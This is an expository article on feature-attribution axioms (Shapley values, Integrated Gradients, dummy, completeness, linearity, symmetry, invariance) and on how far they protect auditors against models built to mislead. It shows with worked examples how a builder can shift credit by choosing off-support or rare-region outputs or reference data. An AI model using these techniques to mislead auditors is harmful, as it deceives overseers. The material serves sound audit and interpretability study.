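# Axioms for feature attribution and what they guarantee about models built to mislead

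## Feature attributions, baselines and the standard axioms

A feature attribution scores how much each input of a machine-learning model contributed to one prediction. Suppose a model rates a loan applicant at 0.8, and the average applicant gets 0.2. An attribution divides the difference of 0.6 among the applicant's features, perhaps 0.5 to income, 0.2 to years of employment and −0.1 to existing debt. Developers use these scores to debug their own models. Auditors and regulators use them to judge models that others built, often with access only to the model's outputs.

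Many formulas could produce scores like these, and it is hard to test which is right. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) reported that no empirical test they could think of could tell whether a fault lay in unnatural test data, the model or the attribution method. They turned to axioms, which are properties that any sensible attribution should have, and kept only methods that satisfy them. By their account, this deals with faults in the attribution method. It does not settle what happens when the fault is in the model.

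One of the axioms requires a score of zero for any input that never changes the output, which seems to be the protection an auditor wants. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) showed that models can be built to mislead two widely used attribution methods. Even when a method obeys the axioms, a model's builder may be able to make it credit an input that does nothing, or give no credit to one that matters. Whether the axioms prevent this depends on their exact wording and on a few choices that whoever computes the scores has to make first.

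### Baselines

The model $f$ is a function that takes $d$ features and returns one number, such as the score for a single class. The explained input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ is the input whose prediction we want to attribute. An attribution is a list $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_d$, where $\phi_i$ is the contribution of feature $i$ to $f(x)$.

A feature's contribution only makes sense relative to an alternative. Blaming a late payment for a refused loan means comparing the refusal with what would have happened without the late payment. The baseline, written $x'$, is this alternative, a reference input or set of reference inputs that stands for "feature absent". Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image for image models and a vector of zeros for text models. Other common choices are the average of the data or many inputs drawn from it.

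The choice of baseline can change the attributions. Sarpong and Commey (2026) illustrate this in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, with the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the explained input $(1,1)$. With the baseline $(0,0)$, the two standard methods described below both give each feature 1/2. With the baseline $(1,0)$, Integrated Gradients gives $(0, 1)$, because the first feature has the same value in the baseline as in the explained input. Both results are valid, since each explains how the prediction differs from the model's output at a different baseline.

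### Coalitions and value functions

The older of the two standard methods comes from cooperative game theory, where the problem is to divide a joint payoff among players. The method treats features as the players. A coalition $S$ is the subset of features treated as known, and the value function $v(S)$ is the rule that defines the model's output when only those features are known.

Most models cannot run on half an input, so somebody has to decide what goes in the empty slots. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, set out three common ways to fill them. Write $x_S$ for the known features at their actual values and $\bar S$ for the missing ones. A fixed baseline puts the baseline's values in the empty slots:

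$$v(S) = f(x_S,\, x'_{\bar S}).$$

The marginal rule draws the missing values from the data without regard to the known ones, and averages the model's output:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,\, X_{\bar S})\big].$$

The conditional rule also averages, but only over missing values that go with the known ones:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,\, X_{\bar S}) \,\big|\, X_S = x_S\big].$$

For an applicant aged 22 whose years of employment are missing, the marginal rule draws that value from all applicants, so it sometimes evaluates the model on a 22-year-old with thirty years of employment. The conditional rule draws only from applicants aged 22, so it stays on the data support, the set of inputs that can occur under the data distribution. The fixed baseline and the marginal rule can both leave the support. The marginal and conditional rules agree if the features are statistically independent, but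 real features seldom are.

The marginal rule leaves open whether to draw several missing features together from one real record or to draw each one separately. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, show that this choice can change the model's average output. Their example uses the model $x_1 x_2$ and two binary features that are always equal, each 0 or 1 with probability 1/2. The average output is 1/2 if the features are drawn together but 1/4 if they are drawn separately, because then both are 1 only a quarter of the time. From here on, missing features are drawn together from the same record.

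### The Shapley value

Once a value function is in place, the Shapley value turns it into scores:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

Here $N$ is the full set of $d$ features, and the sum runs over every coalition $S$ that leaves out feature $i$. The bracket is the marginal contribution of $i$ to $S$, which is how much the output changes when $i$ becomes known in addition to the features in $S$. This use of "marginal" is unrelated to the marginal rule above. If the features are put in a random order, with all orders equally likely, the fraction in front is the probability that the features ahead of $i$ are exactly the members of $S$. So the Shapley value of a feature is the average change in output when that feature becomes known, over all the orders in which the features could become known.

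With two features there are only two orders, and the formula shrinks to

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\big[v(\{1\}) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac12\big[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\big],$$

with the same expression for $\phi_2$ after exchanging 1 and 2. The empty set $\varnothing$ is the coalition in which nothing is known, and $v(\varnothing)$ is the baseline prediction.

Shapley values that use the marginal rule are marginal attributions, which many papers and software packages call interventional. Shapley values that use the conditional rule are conditional attributions. The formula is the same and only $v$ differs, so an auditor cannot tell from the phrase "we used Shapley values" which kind was computed.

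### Integrated Gradients

The second standard method replaces coalitions with calculus. It moves from the baseline to the explained input in a straight line, and at each point on the way it measures how fast the output responds to each feature:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + t\,(x - x')\big)\,dt.$$

The variable $t$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the explained input. The partial derivative $\partial f/\partial x_i$ is the rate at which the output changes when only feature $i$ changes. The integral averages that rate along the line, and the factor $x_i - x'_i$ multiplies the average by the feature's change from the baseline.

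Integrated Gradients is a path method. Any smooth path $\gamma(t)$ from the baseline $x'$ to the explained input $x$ defines such a method, which scores feature $i$ by integrating $\partial f/\partial x_i$ at $\gamma(t)$ times $\gamma_i'(t)$, the rate at which that feature changes, over $t$. The Shapley value with a fixed baseline is closely related. Each order of the features gives a path that changes them one at a time from their baseline values to their values in $x$, and the Shapley value averages the scores from all $d!$ such paths.

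The Shapley value and Integrated Gradients can give different attributions for the same function. Let $f = (x_1 + x_2)^3$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(5,1)$, so the output rises from 0 to 216. For the Shapley value, feature 1 adds 125 if it comes first and $216 - 1 = 215$ if it comes second, which averages to 170. Feature 2 adds 1 or $216 - 125 = 91$, which averages to 46. For Integrated Gradients, both partial derivatives along the line equal $3(6t)^2 = 108t^2$, whose integral is 36. Multiplying by the distances 5 and 1 gives 180 and 36. Both pairs add up to 216. Sundararajan and Najmi, who use this example, find the second pair a bit more principled because it keeps the 5:1 ratio of the inputs, but the five axioms below do not rule out the first.

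Integrated Gradients needs derivatives, so it does not apply to decision trees, whose output changes in jumps. It can also fail on neural networks. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give the example of $\max(x_1, x_2)$. The straight line from the baseline $(0,0)$ to the explained input $(1,1)$ follows $x_1 = x_2$, where the partial derivatives do not exist.

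### The five axioms

The axioms have several names, partly because game theorists and machine-learning researchers arrived at them separately. The versions here are statements about the model $f$. The score that an attribution method gives feature $i$ of input $x$ under $f$ is written $\phi_i(f, x)$.

The dummy axiom concerns a globally inert feature, one that never changes the output whatever the other features are, on or off the data support. If

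$$f(z_i, z_{-i}) = f(z'_i, z_{-i}) \quad \text{for all } z_i,\ z'_i,\ z_{-i},$$

where $z_{-i}$ stands for all the features except $i$, then $\phi_i(f, x) = 0$ for every explained input $x$. Game theorists call this the null player axiom, and Sundararajan and colleagues call it Sensitivity(b). It was not a separate item on the original list. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value*, Lloyd Shapley used three axioms, and the first of them covered this case: if only the members of some group $T$ affect the payoff, the scores in $T$ must add up to all of $v(T)$. Add an irrelevant player to $T$ and the total stays the same, so that player's score has to be zero.

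Conditional attribution breaks the dummy axiom. In an example from Sundararajan and Najmi, the model is $f = x_2^2$ and never uses $x_1$. Nearly all the data points are $(1,1)$ or $(1,2)$, in equal numbers, and a very small fraction are $(5,5)$. At $(5,5)$, $x_2 = 5$ can be inferred from $x_1 = 5$. The value function therefore rises from about 2.5 to 25 when either feature becomes known, and each feature gets a score of about 11.25.

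This is consistent with the null player axiom in Shapley's theorem, as Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) explain in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. The theorem guarantees a zero to any feature that makes no difference to the value function $v$, but an auditor cares about the model $f$. With a fixed baseline or the marginal rule, the guarantee also applies to features that $f$ does not depend on. In those cases $v(S \cup \{i\})$ and $v(S)$ differ only in the value that goes into slot $i$, so they are equal if $f$ does not depend on that slot. With the conditional rule, $v$ can change even if $f$ ignores slot $i$, because learning $x_i$ changes the draws for the other features. A claim that a method "satisfies the Shapley axioms" is therefore of little use unless it is clear whether it refers to $v$ or to $f$.

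Completeness, or efficiency in game theory, is an accounting rule:

$$\sum_{i=1}^d \phi_i(f, x) = f(x) - f(x').$$

For marginal and conditional attributions, the average prediction $\mathbb{E}[f(X)]$ replaces $f(x')$. The plain gradient at the explained input breaks this rule. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with a one-feature model, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 at the baseline $x = 0$ to 1 at the explained input $x = 2$, but the function is flat beyond $x = 1$, so the gradient at 2 is zero and the only feature gets no credit.

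Completeness fixes the sum of the feature scores but generally not how it is divided among them. The exception is when the baseline and the explained input differ in a single feature and the others score zero, so that feature's score equals the whole difference in the model's output. A weaker axiom, Sensitivity(a), requires only that the differing feature's score not be zero if the outputs differ. Some papers shorten the name to "sensitivity", while others use that word for the dummy axiom.

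Linearity requires the scores of a weighted sum of models to be the weighted sum of their scores:

$$\phi_i(\alpha f + \beta g,\, x) = \alpha\,\phi_i(f, x) + \beta\,\phi_i(g, x).$$

Under linearity, a company that averages two models can average their attributions to explain the result. One rule that violates linearity divides $f(x) - f(x')$ among the features in proportion to the effect each has when it alone moves from its baseline to its actual value. With baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, this rule gives $(2, 0)$ for $x_1 + x_1 x_2$ and $(0, 1)$ for $x_2$, but it gives $(1.5, 1.5)$ for the sum of those models, where linearity requires $(2, 1)$. The rule satisfies completeness and gives inert features zero, so those two properties together do not imply linearity.

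The symmetry axiom applies when swapping features $i$ and $j$ never changes the output of $f$. If also $x_i = x_j$ and $x'_i = x'_j$, then

$$\phi_i(f, x) = \phi_j(f, x).$$

A method that adds features in one fixed order, instead of averaging over orders, breaks the symmetry axiom. For $x_1 x_2 x_3$ at $(1,1,1)$ with an all-zero baseline, the output stays at 0 until the last feature is added, so the scores are $(0, 0, 1)$, whereas the Shapley value gives each feature 1/3.

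When the baseline is a distribution, researchers disagree about what symmetry should require. Take $f = x_1 + x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent and equal 2 with probabilities $p$ and $q$, and 1 otherwise. At $(2,2)$ the marginal attribution is $(1-p,\ 1-q)$, so the features get different attributions unless $p = q$. Sundararajan and Najmi count this as a failure of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues do not, because a value further from its own average contributes more to an unusual prediction. The second view seems right, since the axiom applies only to features with equal baselines, and features with different averages do not have equal baselines.

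Finally, implementation invariance says that only the function matters, however somebody coded it. In its weak form, two models with equal outputs on every possible input must get equal attributions:

$$f(z) = g(z)\ \text{ for all } z \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \phi_i(f, x) = \phi_i(g, x)\ \text{ for every } i.$$

Deep SHAP, a fast approximation that applies the Shapley rule one network layer at a time, violates weak invariance. Sundararajan and Najmi show this with $x_1 x_2 x_3$, setting every feature to 1 and using a baseline of zeros. If the network multiplies $x_1$ and $x_2$ first, the scores are $(1/4, 1/4, 1/2)$. If it multiplies $x_2$ and $x_3$ first, they are $(1/2, 1/4, 1/4)$. A builder could therefore move credit between features by reordering the multiplication, without changing any output. A method that only queries the model's outputs satisfies weak invariance automatically. Janzing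 and colleagues remark that the axiom is meaningful only as a condition on algorithms, not on functions.

Lin and colleagues distinguish a strong form, in which the two models need to agree only on the data support:

$$f(z) = g(z)\ \text{ for all } z \text{ in the data support} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \phi_i(f, x) = \phi_i(g, x)\ \text{ for every } i.$$

This requirement is stricter because it covers more pairs of models. Someone who tests models only on real data cannot tell the two models in such a pair apart.

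Most of this list is uncontroversial. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) includes linearity, weak implementation invariance, Sensitivity(a) and a version of dummy among its standard properties, and notes that the methods it compares generally satisfy them easily. However, in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) argue that completeness and dummy together are too restrictive, and they keep only linearity from the usual set. Part of their argument is that when a model uses a single feature, those two axioms determine every score, giving that feature the whole difference from the baseline and the others zero. An auditor may welcome this restriction, but it constrains only the attribution method, not the builder's choice of model.

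### A running example

A model with two features is enough to show most of what a builder can do. Let both features be binary and always equal in the data, each 0 or 1 with probability 1/2. They might be two database fields that record the same fact. Let the model $h$ have these outputs:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Probability in the data | $h(x_1, x_2)$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
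| 1 | 0 | 0 | $a$ |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | $b$ |

The inputs in the last two rows never occur, so no test on real data reveals anything about $a$ and $b$. The builder can set them to any numbers without changing any prediction a user sees.

Janzing and colleagues use this data distribution with the model $x_1$, and *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) uses it with $x_1 + x_2$. The model $x_1$, where $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, is the natural place to start because its behavior is clear. Feature 2 is globally inert in this model.

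Take the explained input $(1,1)$ and the marginal rule. With nothing known, both features come from the data together, and the average output is $v(\varnothing) = 1/2$. With feature 1 known to be 1, the rule draws feature 2 as 0 or 1 with equal chance:

$$v(\{1\}) = \tfrac12 h(1,0) + \tfrac12 h(1,1) = \tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot 1 = 1.$$

With feature 2 known to be 1, the rule draws feature 1:

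$$v(\{2\}) = \tfrac12 h(0,1) + \tfrac12 h(1,1) = \tfrac12 \cdot 0 + \tfrac12 \cdot 1 = \tfrac12.$$

With both known, $v(\{1,2\}) = h(1,1) = 1$. The two-feature Shapley formula then gives

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\big(1 - \tfrac12\big) + \tfrac12\big(1 - \tfrac12\big) = \tfrac12, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12\big(\tfrac12 - \tfrac12\big) + \tfrac12\big(1 - 1\big) = 0.$$

The attribution is $(1/2, 0)$. The scores add up to $1 - 1/2$, as completeness requires, and the inert feature gets zero, as the dummy axiom requires. But the calculation also uses $h(1,0)$ and $h(0,1)$, the outputs on inputs that never occur, so the scores depend on values the builder is free to choose.

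## Deciding what "inert" means and what the model's builder can change

In the running example, feature 2 of the model $x_1$ scores zero, as the dummy axiom requires. An auditor might still object, because feature 2 equals feature 1 in every record and so predicts the model's output perfectly.

Whether the zero score is right depends on what "inert" means, and researchers have several incompatible definitions. A guarantee has to be based on one of them. It also has to limit what the model's builder can change, since no axiom helps against a builder who can make up the scores.

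### Definitions of an inert feature

*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) sorts the common definitions of "inert" by what the feature has to be irrelevant to, and calls each definition a null.

Functional nulls concern only the model $f$. A global functional null is the same as a globally inert feature. Feature $i$ is a local functional null at $x$ if $f$ does not depend on it in some neighborhood of $x$, and a pointwise functional null if $\partial f/\partial x_i = 0$ at $x$. For a differentiable model, global implies local and local implies pointwise, but the reverse implications do not hold. The model $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ is flat beyond $x = 1$, so its only feature is a local null at 2 but not a global one. The model $x^2$ has zero slope at 0 but is not flat on any interval around 0, so its feature is only a pointwise null there.

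Statistical nulls need a data distribution and a response $Y$, which can be the model's output or the real outcome that the model tries to predict. Feature $i$ is a marginal null if it is independent of $Y$, and a conditional null if it adds nothing about $Y$ to what the other features already reveal:

$$X_i \perp Y \quad \text{(marginal)}, \qquad X_i \perp Y \mid X_{-i} \quad \text{(conditional)}.$$

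"Marginal" here means that the feature is considered alone. Neither statistical null implies the other. If $Y$ is 1 exactly when two independent coin flips differ, each flip alone gives no information about $Y$, but the two together determine it. Each flip is a marginal null but not a conditional one. When two features are identical copies and informative about $Y$, each is a conditional null but not a marginal one. A conditional null that is independent of all the other features is also a marginal null.

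Let $R^*$ be the lowest expected loss that any model in some chosen class can reach, and $R^*_{-i}$ the lowest it can reach without feature $i$. Feature $i$ is a risk-based null if $R^*_{-i} = R^*$. Whether this holds depends on both the class of models and the loss. Raskutti and colleagues take $X_1$ uniform between −1 and 1, with $X_2 = X_1^2$ and $Y = X_2$. Feature 2 is a conditional null because $X_1$ already determines $Y$. But a linear model cannot compute $X_1^2$ from $X_1$, so feature 2 is not a risk-based null for the class of linear models. Squared error depends only on how well a model predicts the mean of $Y$, so a feature that affects only the spread of $Y$ is a risk-based null under that loss. The risk-based and conditional nulls coincide if the class is rich enough and only the true distribution of $Y$ minimizes the loss.

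Finally, a feature is a causal null if setting it to different values never changes the distribution of $Y$:

$$P(Y \mid do(X_i = z)) = P(Y \mid do(X_i = z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'.$$

The notation $do(X_i = z)$ means setting the feature to $z$ rather than observing that value. If $X$ causes $M$ and $M$ causes $Y$, then $X$ is a conditional null once $M$ is among the features, but it is not a causal null. In a randomized experiment, the causal null is the same as the marginal null.

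If $Y$ is the model's output, a global functional null is also a conditional null, because the other features already fix the output, but the converse fails when features are redundant. For example, if $x_1 = x_2$ in all the data, both features of $\tfrac12 x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2$ are conditional nulls, although the model uses both. Raskutti and colleagues prove that the two notions agree if the output is a smooth enough function of the features and the feature in question can still vary continuously when the others are held fixed. Even then, they agree only on inputs that the data can produce, so knowing that a feature is a conditional null doesn't tell us what the model does off the data support.

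### Logical irrelevance

A separate line of work defines irrelevance for one prediction at a time, using logic instead of probability. Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022), in *Feature Necessity &amp; Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations*, start from sets of features that are sufficient for a prediction. A set $S$ is sufficient at the explained input $x$ if fixing those features guarantees the prediction, whatever the others do:

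$$f(z) = f(x) \quad \text{for every input } z \text{ with } z_S = x_S.$$

A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature makes it insufficient. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, necessary if it belongs to all of them, and irrelevant if it belongs to none.

One of their examples is a classifier with four binary features. It outputs 1 if $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, if $x_1 = x_4 = 1$ or if $x_3 = x_4 = 1$, and 0 otherwise. At $(0,1,0,0)$ the output is 0, and the minimal sufficient sets are $\{1,3\}$ and $\{1,4\}$. Feature 1 is necessary, features 3 and 4 are relevant, and feature 2 is irrelevant. Changing feature 2 or feature 3 alone would not change the output, but changing features 3 and 4 together would, so the definition counts feature 3 as relevant.

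Feature 2 is not globally inert in this classifier, because changing it alone changes the output at $(1,1,0,0)$. However, a feature is globally inert exactly when it is logically irrelevant to every prediction. Removing a globally inert feature from a sufficient set leaves the set sufficient, so no minimal set contains it. Conversely, if changing feature $i$ alone changes the output at some input, then every sufficient set at that input contains $i$.

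For models with numerical outputs, *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) replaces "the same prediction" with "a similar prediction", where the user decides what counts as similar. A builder can therefore make a model that uses a feature which still counts as logically irrelevant. For example, if the outputs in the running example are $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0$, and the user treats differences of up to 0.2 as negligible, feature 2 is logically irrelevant at $(1,1)$.

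Logical irrelevance can also be hard to check. It is easy for decision trees, but Huang and colleagues prove that deciding relevance is NP-hard even for classifiers whose output never falls when an input rises.

### Feature 2 under each definition

The table applies these definitions to the model $x_1$ at the explained input $(1,1)$, with the model's output as $Y$. For the local and pointwise nulls, $x_1$ and $x_2$ can take any real value.

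| Definition | Is feature 1 inert? | Is feature 2 inert? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Functional null (global, local or pointwise) | No | Yes |
| Marginal null | No | No |
| Conditional null | Yes | Yes |
| Risk-based null | Yes | Yes |
| Causal null | No | Depends on how the fields are linked |
| Logically irrelevant, over all four inputs | No | Yes |
| Logically irrelevant, over real records only | No | No |

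Each feature makes the other redundant, so the conditional and risk-based definitions classify both as inert, even the one the model uses. Under the causal definition, the answer depends on facts that are not in the data. Overwriting field 2 has no effect on the model's output if the two database fields are separate entries, but it changes the output the next day if a nightly job copies field 2 into field 1.

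The last row uses a variant from *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) that checks sufficiency only on a sample of inputs. If the sample contains just the real records $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, fixing $x_2 = 1$ guarantees an output of 1, so feature 2 becomes relevant.

*How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) defines when a feature can be discarded over a region. Any two inputs in the region that agree on all the other features must get the same output. This is global inertness when the region is the whole input space, but over the data support a feature can meet the condition just because no two inputs differ in that feature alone. In the running example, no two different records agree on either feature, so both features can be discarded over the support, whatever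 the model is. An axiom that gave zero to every such feature would contradict completeness, which requires the two scores at $(1,1)$ to add up to 1/2.

### Inert in the model or inert in the world

Most disputes about whether an unused feature deserves credit come from confusing whether the model uses the feature with whether the feature is related to the real-world outcome. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, separate the two questions using health-survey records of 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index (BMI). BMI is globally inert in this model, so marginal attribution gives it zero, but conditional attribution gives it credit.

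Two further experiments suggest that each answer has its use. In one, Chen and colleagues took a model of loan defaults and reset applicants' features one at a time to their average values, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted risk fell much further when the ranking came from marginal attributions. In the other, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 genes out of 1,000, and conditional attributions recovered more of the 40. A rejected applicant needs to know what the model responds to, whereas a biologist cares little about which of several correlated genes a particular model picked. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) makes the same distinction between explaining a model and exploring data. Still, a conditional score is weak evidence about causes, because correlation alone can produce one.

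Global inertness is the natural definition for an auditor who suspects that a builder has shifted credit between features, because that suspicion is about the model. It is the wrong definition for proxy discrimination, because a lender can make sex globally inert by deleting it from the model's inputs while the predictions still follow sex through occupation or shopping habits. Demographic parity, a common fairness criterion, is the marginal null applied to the protected attribute, as Raskutti and colleagues point out, and the dummy axiom does not help assess it.

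### What the builder controls

According to *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), a builder who also supplies the explanations can choose the attribution method, its parameters, the exact shape of the model's decision boundary and the reference dataset. An auditor can remove the first two choices by fixing the method and parameters and computing the scores herself.

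An auditor who cannot compute the scores herself will struggle to verify the ones she is given. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies auditors who see only predictions and explanations for a sample of inputs, where each explanation is meant to describe the model in some region around its input. Checking an explanation requires several sampled inputs in its region, and with many features the regions are often so small that the number of inputs needed is prohibitive. The paper's framework does not cover Shapley values, but a builder could invent those just as easily. From here on, the auditor computes the scores herself.

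That leaves four levels of control. At the lowest, the builder can change only how the code computes its outputs, not the outputs themselves. For example, the builder could reorder a network's multiplications to mislead Deep SHAP. Weak implementation invariance rules this out.

At the next level, the builder also chooses the model's outputs outside the data support. In the running example, changing these from $a = 1$, $b = 0$ to $a = 0$, $b = 1$ turns the model $x_1$ into the model $x_2$, and the marginal attribution at $(1,1)$ changes from $(1/2, 0)$ to $(0, 1/2)$. This moves all the credit from feature 1 to feature 2 without violating the dummy axiom, because feature 2 is globally inert in the first model and feature 1 is globally inert in the second.

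A still stronger builder controls the outputs in rare regions, on inputs that do occur but seldom. Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, argue that such a builder can manipulate conditional attributions as well as marginal ones. A small change to the running example shows how. Let $(1,0)$ occur once in a thousand records, so that $(1,1)$ has probability 0.499 and $(0,0)$ keeps its 0.5. For the model $x_1$, the conditional attribution at $(1,1)$ is $(1/4, 1/4)$. Now let the builder raise the output at $(1,0)$ from 1 to 501. The average output doubles from 1/2 to 1, and the average given $x_1 = 1$ becomes

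$$v(\{1\}) = \frac{0.499 \cdot 1 + 0.001 \cdot 501}{0.5} = 2.$$

The conditional attribution is now $(1/2, -1/2)$, although the model's output at $(1,1)$ has not changed. A test set of 1,000 records has more than a one-in-three chance of missing the altered input. Bounded outputs make this attack much weaker. If the model can only output numbers between 0 and 1, changing the output at $(1,0)$ moves neither score by more than 0.002.

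A builder who controls the reference data can change the attributions without touching the model. For the model $x_1$, if a share $p$ of the reference records are $(1,1)$ and the rest are $(0,0)$, the marginal attribution at $(1,1)$ is $(1-p,\ 0)$. Supplying only $(1,1)$ records therefore reduces the credit for feature 1 to zero, but no choice of records gives credit to feature 2, because it is globally inert. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* gives an example with two population groups. With the same model and applicant, replacing a reference set of everyone with one that contains only the applicant's own group moves almost all the credit from one feature to the other.

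### Two directions of guarantee

The dummy axiom guarantees that globally inert features score zero, which addresses an auditor's worry about credit falling on features that do nothing. Any nonzero score therefore proves that the model uses the feature somewhere, though perhaps only on inputs that never occur.

The same guarantee can fail under another definition of "inert". A method that satisfies completeness cannot give zero to every local null. In the ReLU example, the only feature is a local null at 2, but it must score 1 to satisfy completeness.

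An auditor who worries that important inputs may receive no credit needs the converse, that a feature with a score of zero is inert. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg call a version of this property soundness: a feature with a low score should have little effect on the predictions. None of the five axioms guarantees it in general. Sensitivity(a) comes closest, but it applies only if the explained input and the baseline differ in a single feature. Raskutti and colleagues stress that the null player axiom guarantees only that inert features score zero, not the converse, and they distinguish the null that a method targets from the null that a score of zero identifies. Létoffé and colleagues define inert as logically irrelevant and require that a feature score zero if and only if it is inert. Standard Shapley scores can violate this requirement in both directions.

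Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, treat the two directions as the two error rates of a statistical test. The user uses the scores to decide whether the model responds to a feature near the explained input. Specificity is the probability of correctly answering "no" for the worst model that does not respond, and sensitivity is the probability of correctly answering "yes" for the worst model that does. Sensitivity in this sense is unrelated to the axioms of that name. Considering the worst model is appropriate here because the builder picks the model.

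The same measures apply to global inertness. Suppose the auditor calls a feature inert exactly when its score is zero. Her specificity is then 1 by the dummy axiom. But her sensitivity is 0 if even one model uses the feature and the feature still scores zero, as happened earlier with the reference set of $(1,1)$ records.

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* concludes that an examiner who can query the model should ignore the explanations and test the model directly. To test whether a feature is inert, the examiner changes it while holding the others fixed. If the output changes even once, the feature is not globally inert. Proving that it is inert requires testing every possible input, which takes four queries in the running example but more than a billion for a model with 30 binary features.

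## What the axioms determine: the uniqueness theorems

An auditor who cannot test every input may prefer a method whose axioms guarantee that inert features score zero. Advocates of such methods often also claim that only one method satisfies the axioms. That would be useful in a dispute, because neither side could choose a method to get the scores it wants. Several such uniqueness theorems are true, but each needs assumptions that popular summaries leave out, and the best-known one, for Integrated Gradients, was false as first published.

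### Shapley's theorem

Lloyd Shapley's theorem applies to the value function $v$ once the baseline prediction is subtracted, so that $v(\varnothing) = 0$. The Shapley value is the only way of turning $v$ into scores that satisfies completeness, linearity, symmetry and the null player axiom. Symmetry and the null player axiom are defined here in terms of $v$, not the model. Symmetry, for example, requires equal scores for two features that make the same difference to every coalition.

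Gevaert and Saeys (2024) give a short proof in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* that builds every value function from simple ones called unanimity games. The unanimity game $u_R$ for a nonempty coalition $R$ equals 1 if all of $R$ is known and 0 otherwise.

The axioms allow only one way to score this game. A feature outside $R$ never makes a difference, so it gets zero. The features inside $R$ are interchangeable, so they get equal scores. Those scores must add up to 1, so each is $1/|R|$.

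Every value function is a weighted sum of unanimity games, and $v$ determines the weights:

$$v = \sum_{R \neq \varnothing} c_R\, u_R, \qquad c_R = \sum_{L \subseteq R} (-1)^{|R|-|L|}\, v(L).$$

In the language of linear algebra, the $2^d - 1$ unanimity games form a basis. Linearity then fixes the scores for every $v$:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{R \ni i} \frac{c_R}{|R|}.$$

The Shapley value satisfies all four axioms, so it must equal this sum.

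Take the running example with the fixed baseline $(0,0)$ and the explained input $(1,1)$. Then $v(\{1\}) = h(1,0) = a$, $v(\{2\}) = h(0,1) = b$ and $v(\{1,2\}) = 1$. The weights are $a$, $b$ and $1 - a - b$, and splitting the last one equally gives

$$\phi_1 = \frac{1 + a - b}{2}, \qquad \phi_2 = \frac{1 - a + b}{2}.$$

The theorem leaves no freedom in this formula, but the builder still chooses $a$ and $b$.

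The proof depends on symmetry more than it seems to. Gevaert and Saeys, drawing on work by Robert Weber, explain what happens without it if a method satisfies the other three axioms and never gives a negative score when learning more features can only raise $v$. Such a method still averages marginal contributions over orders of the features, but the orders can have any probabilities, and someone has to choose them. In the unanimity game for two features, whichever comes second gets all the credit, so those probabilities determine how the credit is split.

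Lundberg and Lee (2017), who introduced SHAP, the best-known attribution method based on Shapley values, called symmetry redundant. Their theorem relied instead on completeness, a score of zero for missing features, and consistency. Consistency means that if a feature's marginal contributions are all at least as large in one model as in another, its score must be too. Sundararajan and Najmi pointed out that scoring each feature by its marginal contribution when features are added in one fixed order satisfies all three properties but breaks symmetry. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (Van Batenburg, 2025) also gives a counterexample, and proves the theorem with symmetry restored. An auditor who checked only the three properties could be looking at scores from an order that puts a sensitive feature first, where it gets no credit for its interactions with later features.

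### One function, two attributions

Shapley's theorem covers only methods that depend on $v$ alone. With a fixed baseline, $v$ contains only the model's outputs at inputs where each feature has either its baseline or its actual value. Integrated Gradients uses derivatives at points in between, so the theorem does not apply to it.

The function $F = x_1 x_2^2$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and explained input $(1,1)$, shows the difference. The output is 0 unless both features are present, so $v$ is the unanimity game for two features and the Shapley value is $(1/2, 1/2)$. For Integrated Gradients, the partial derivatives are $x_2^2$ and $2x_1x_2$. At the point $(t,t)$ on the line they equal $t^2$ and $2t^2$, so

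$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = \int_0^1 t^2\,dt = \tfrac13, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_2 = \int_0^1 2t^2\,dt = \tfrac23.$$

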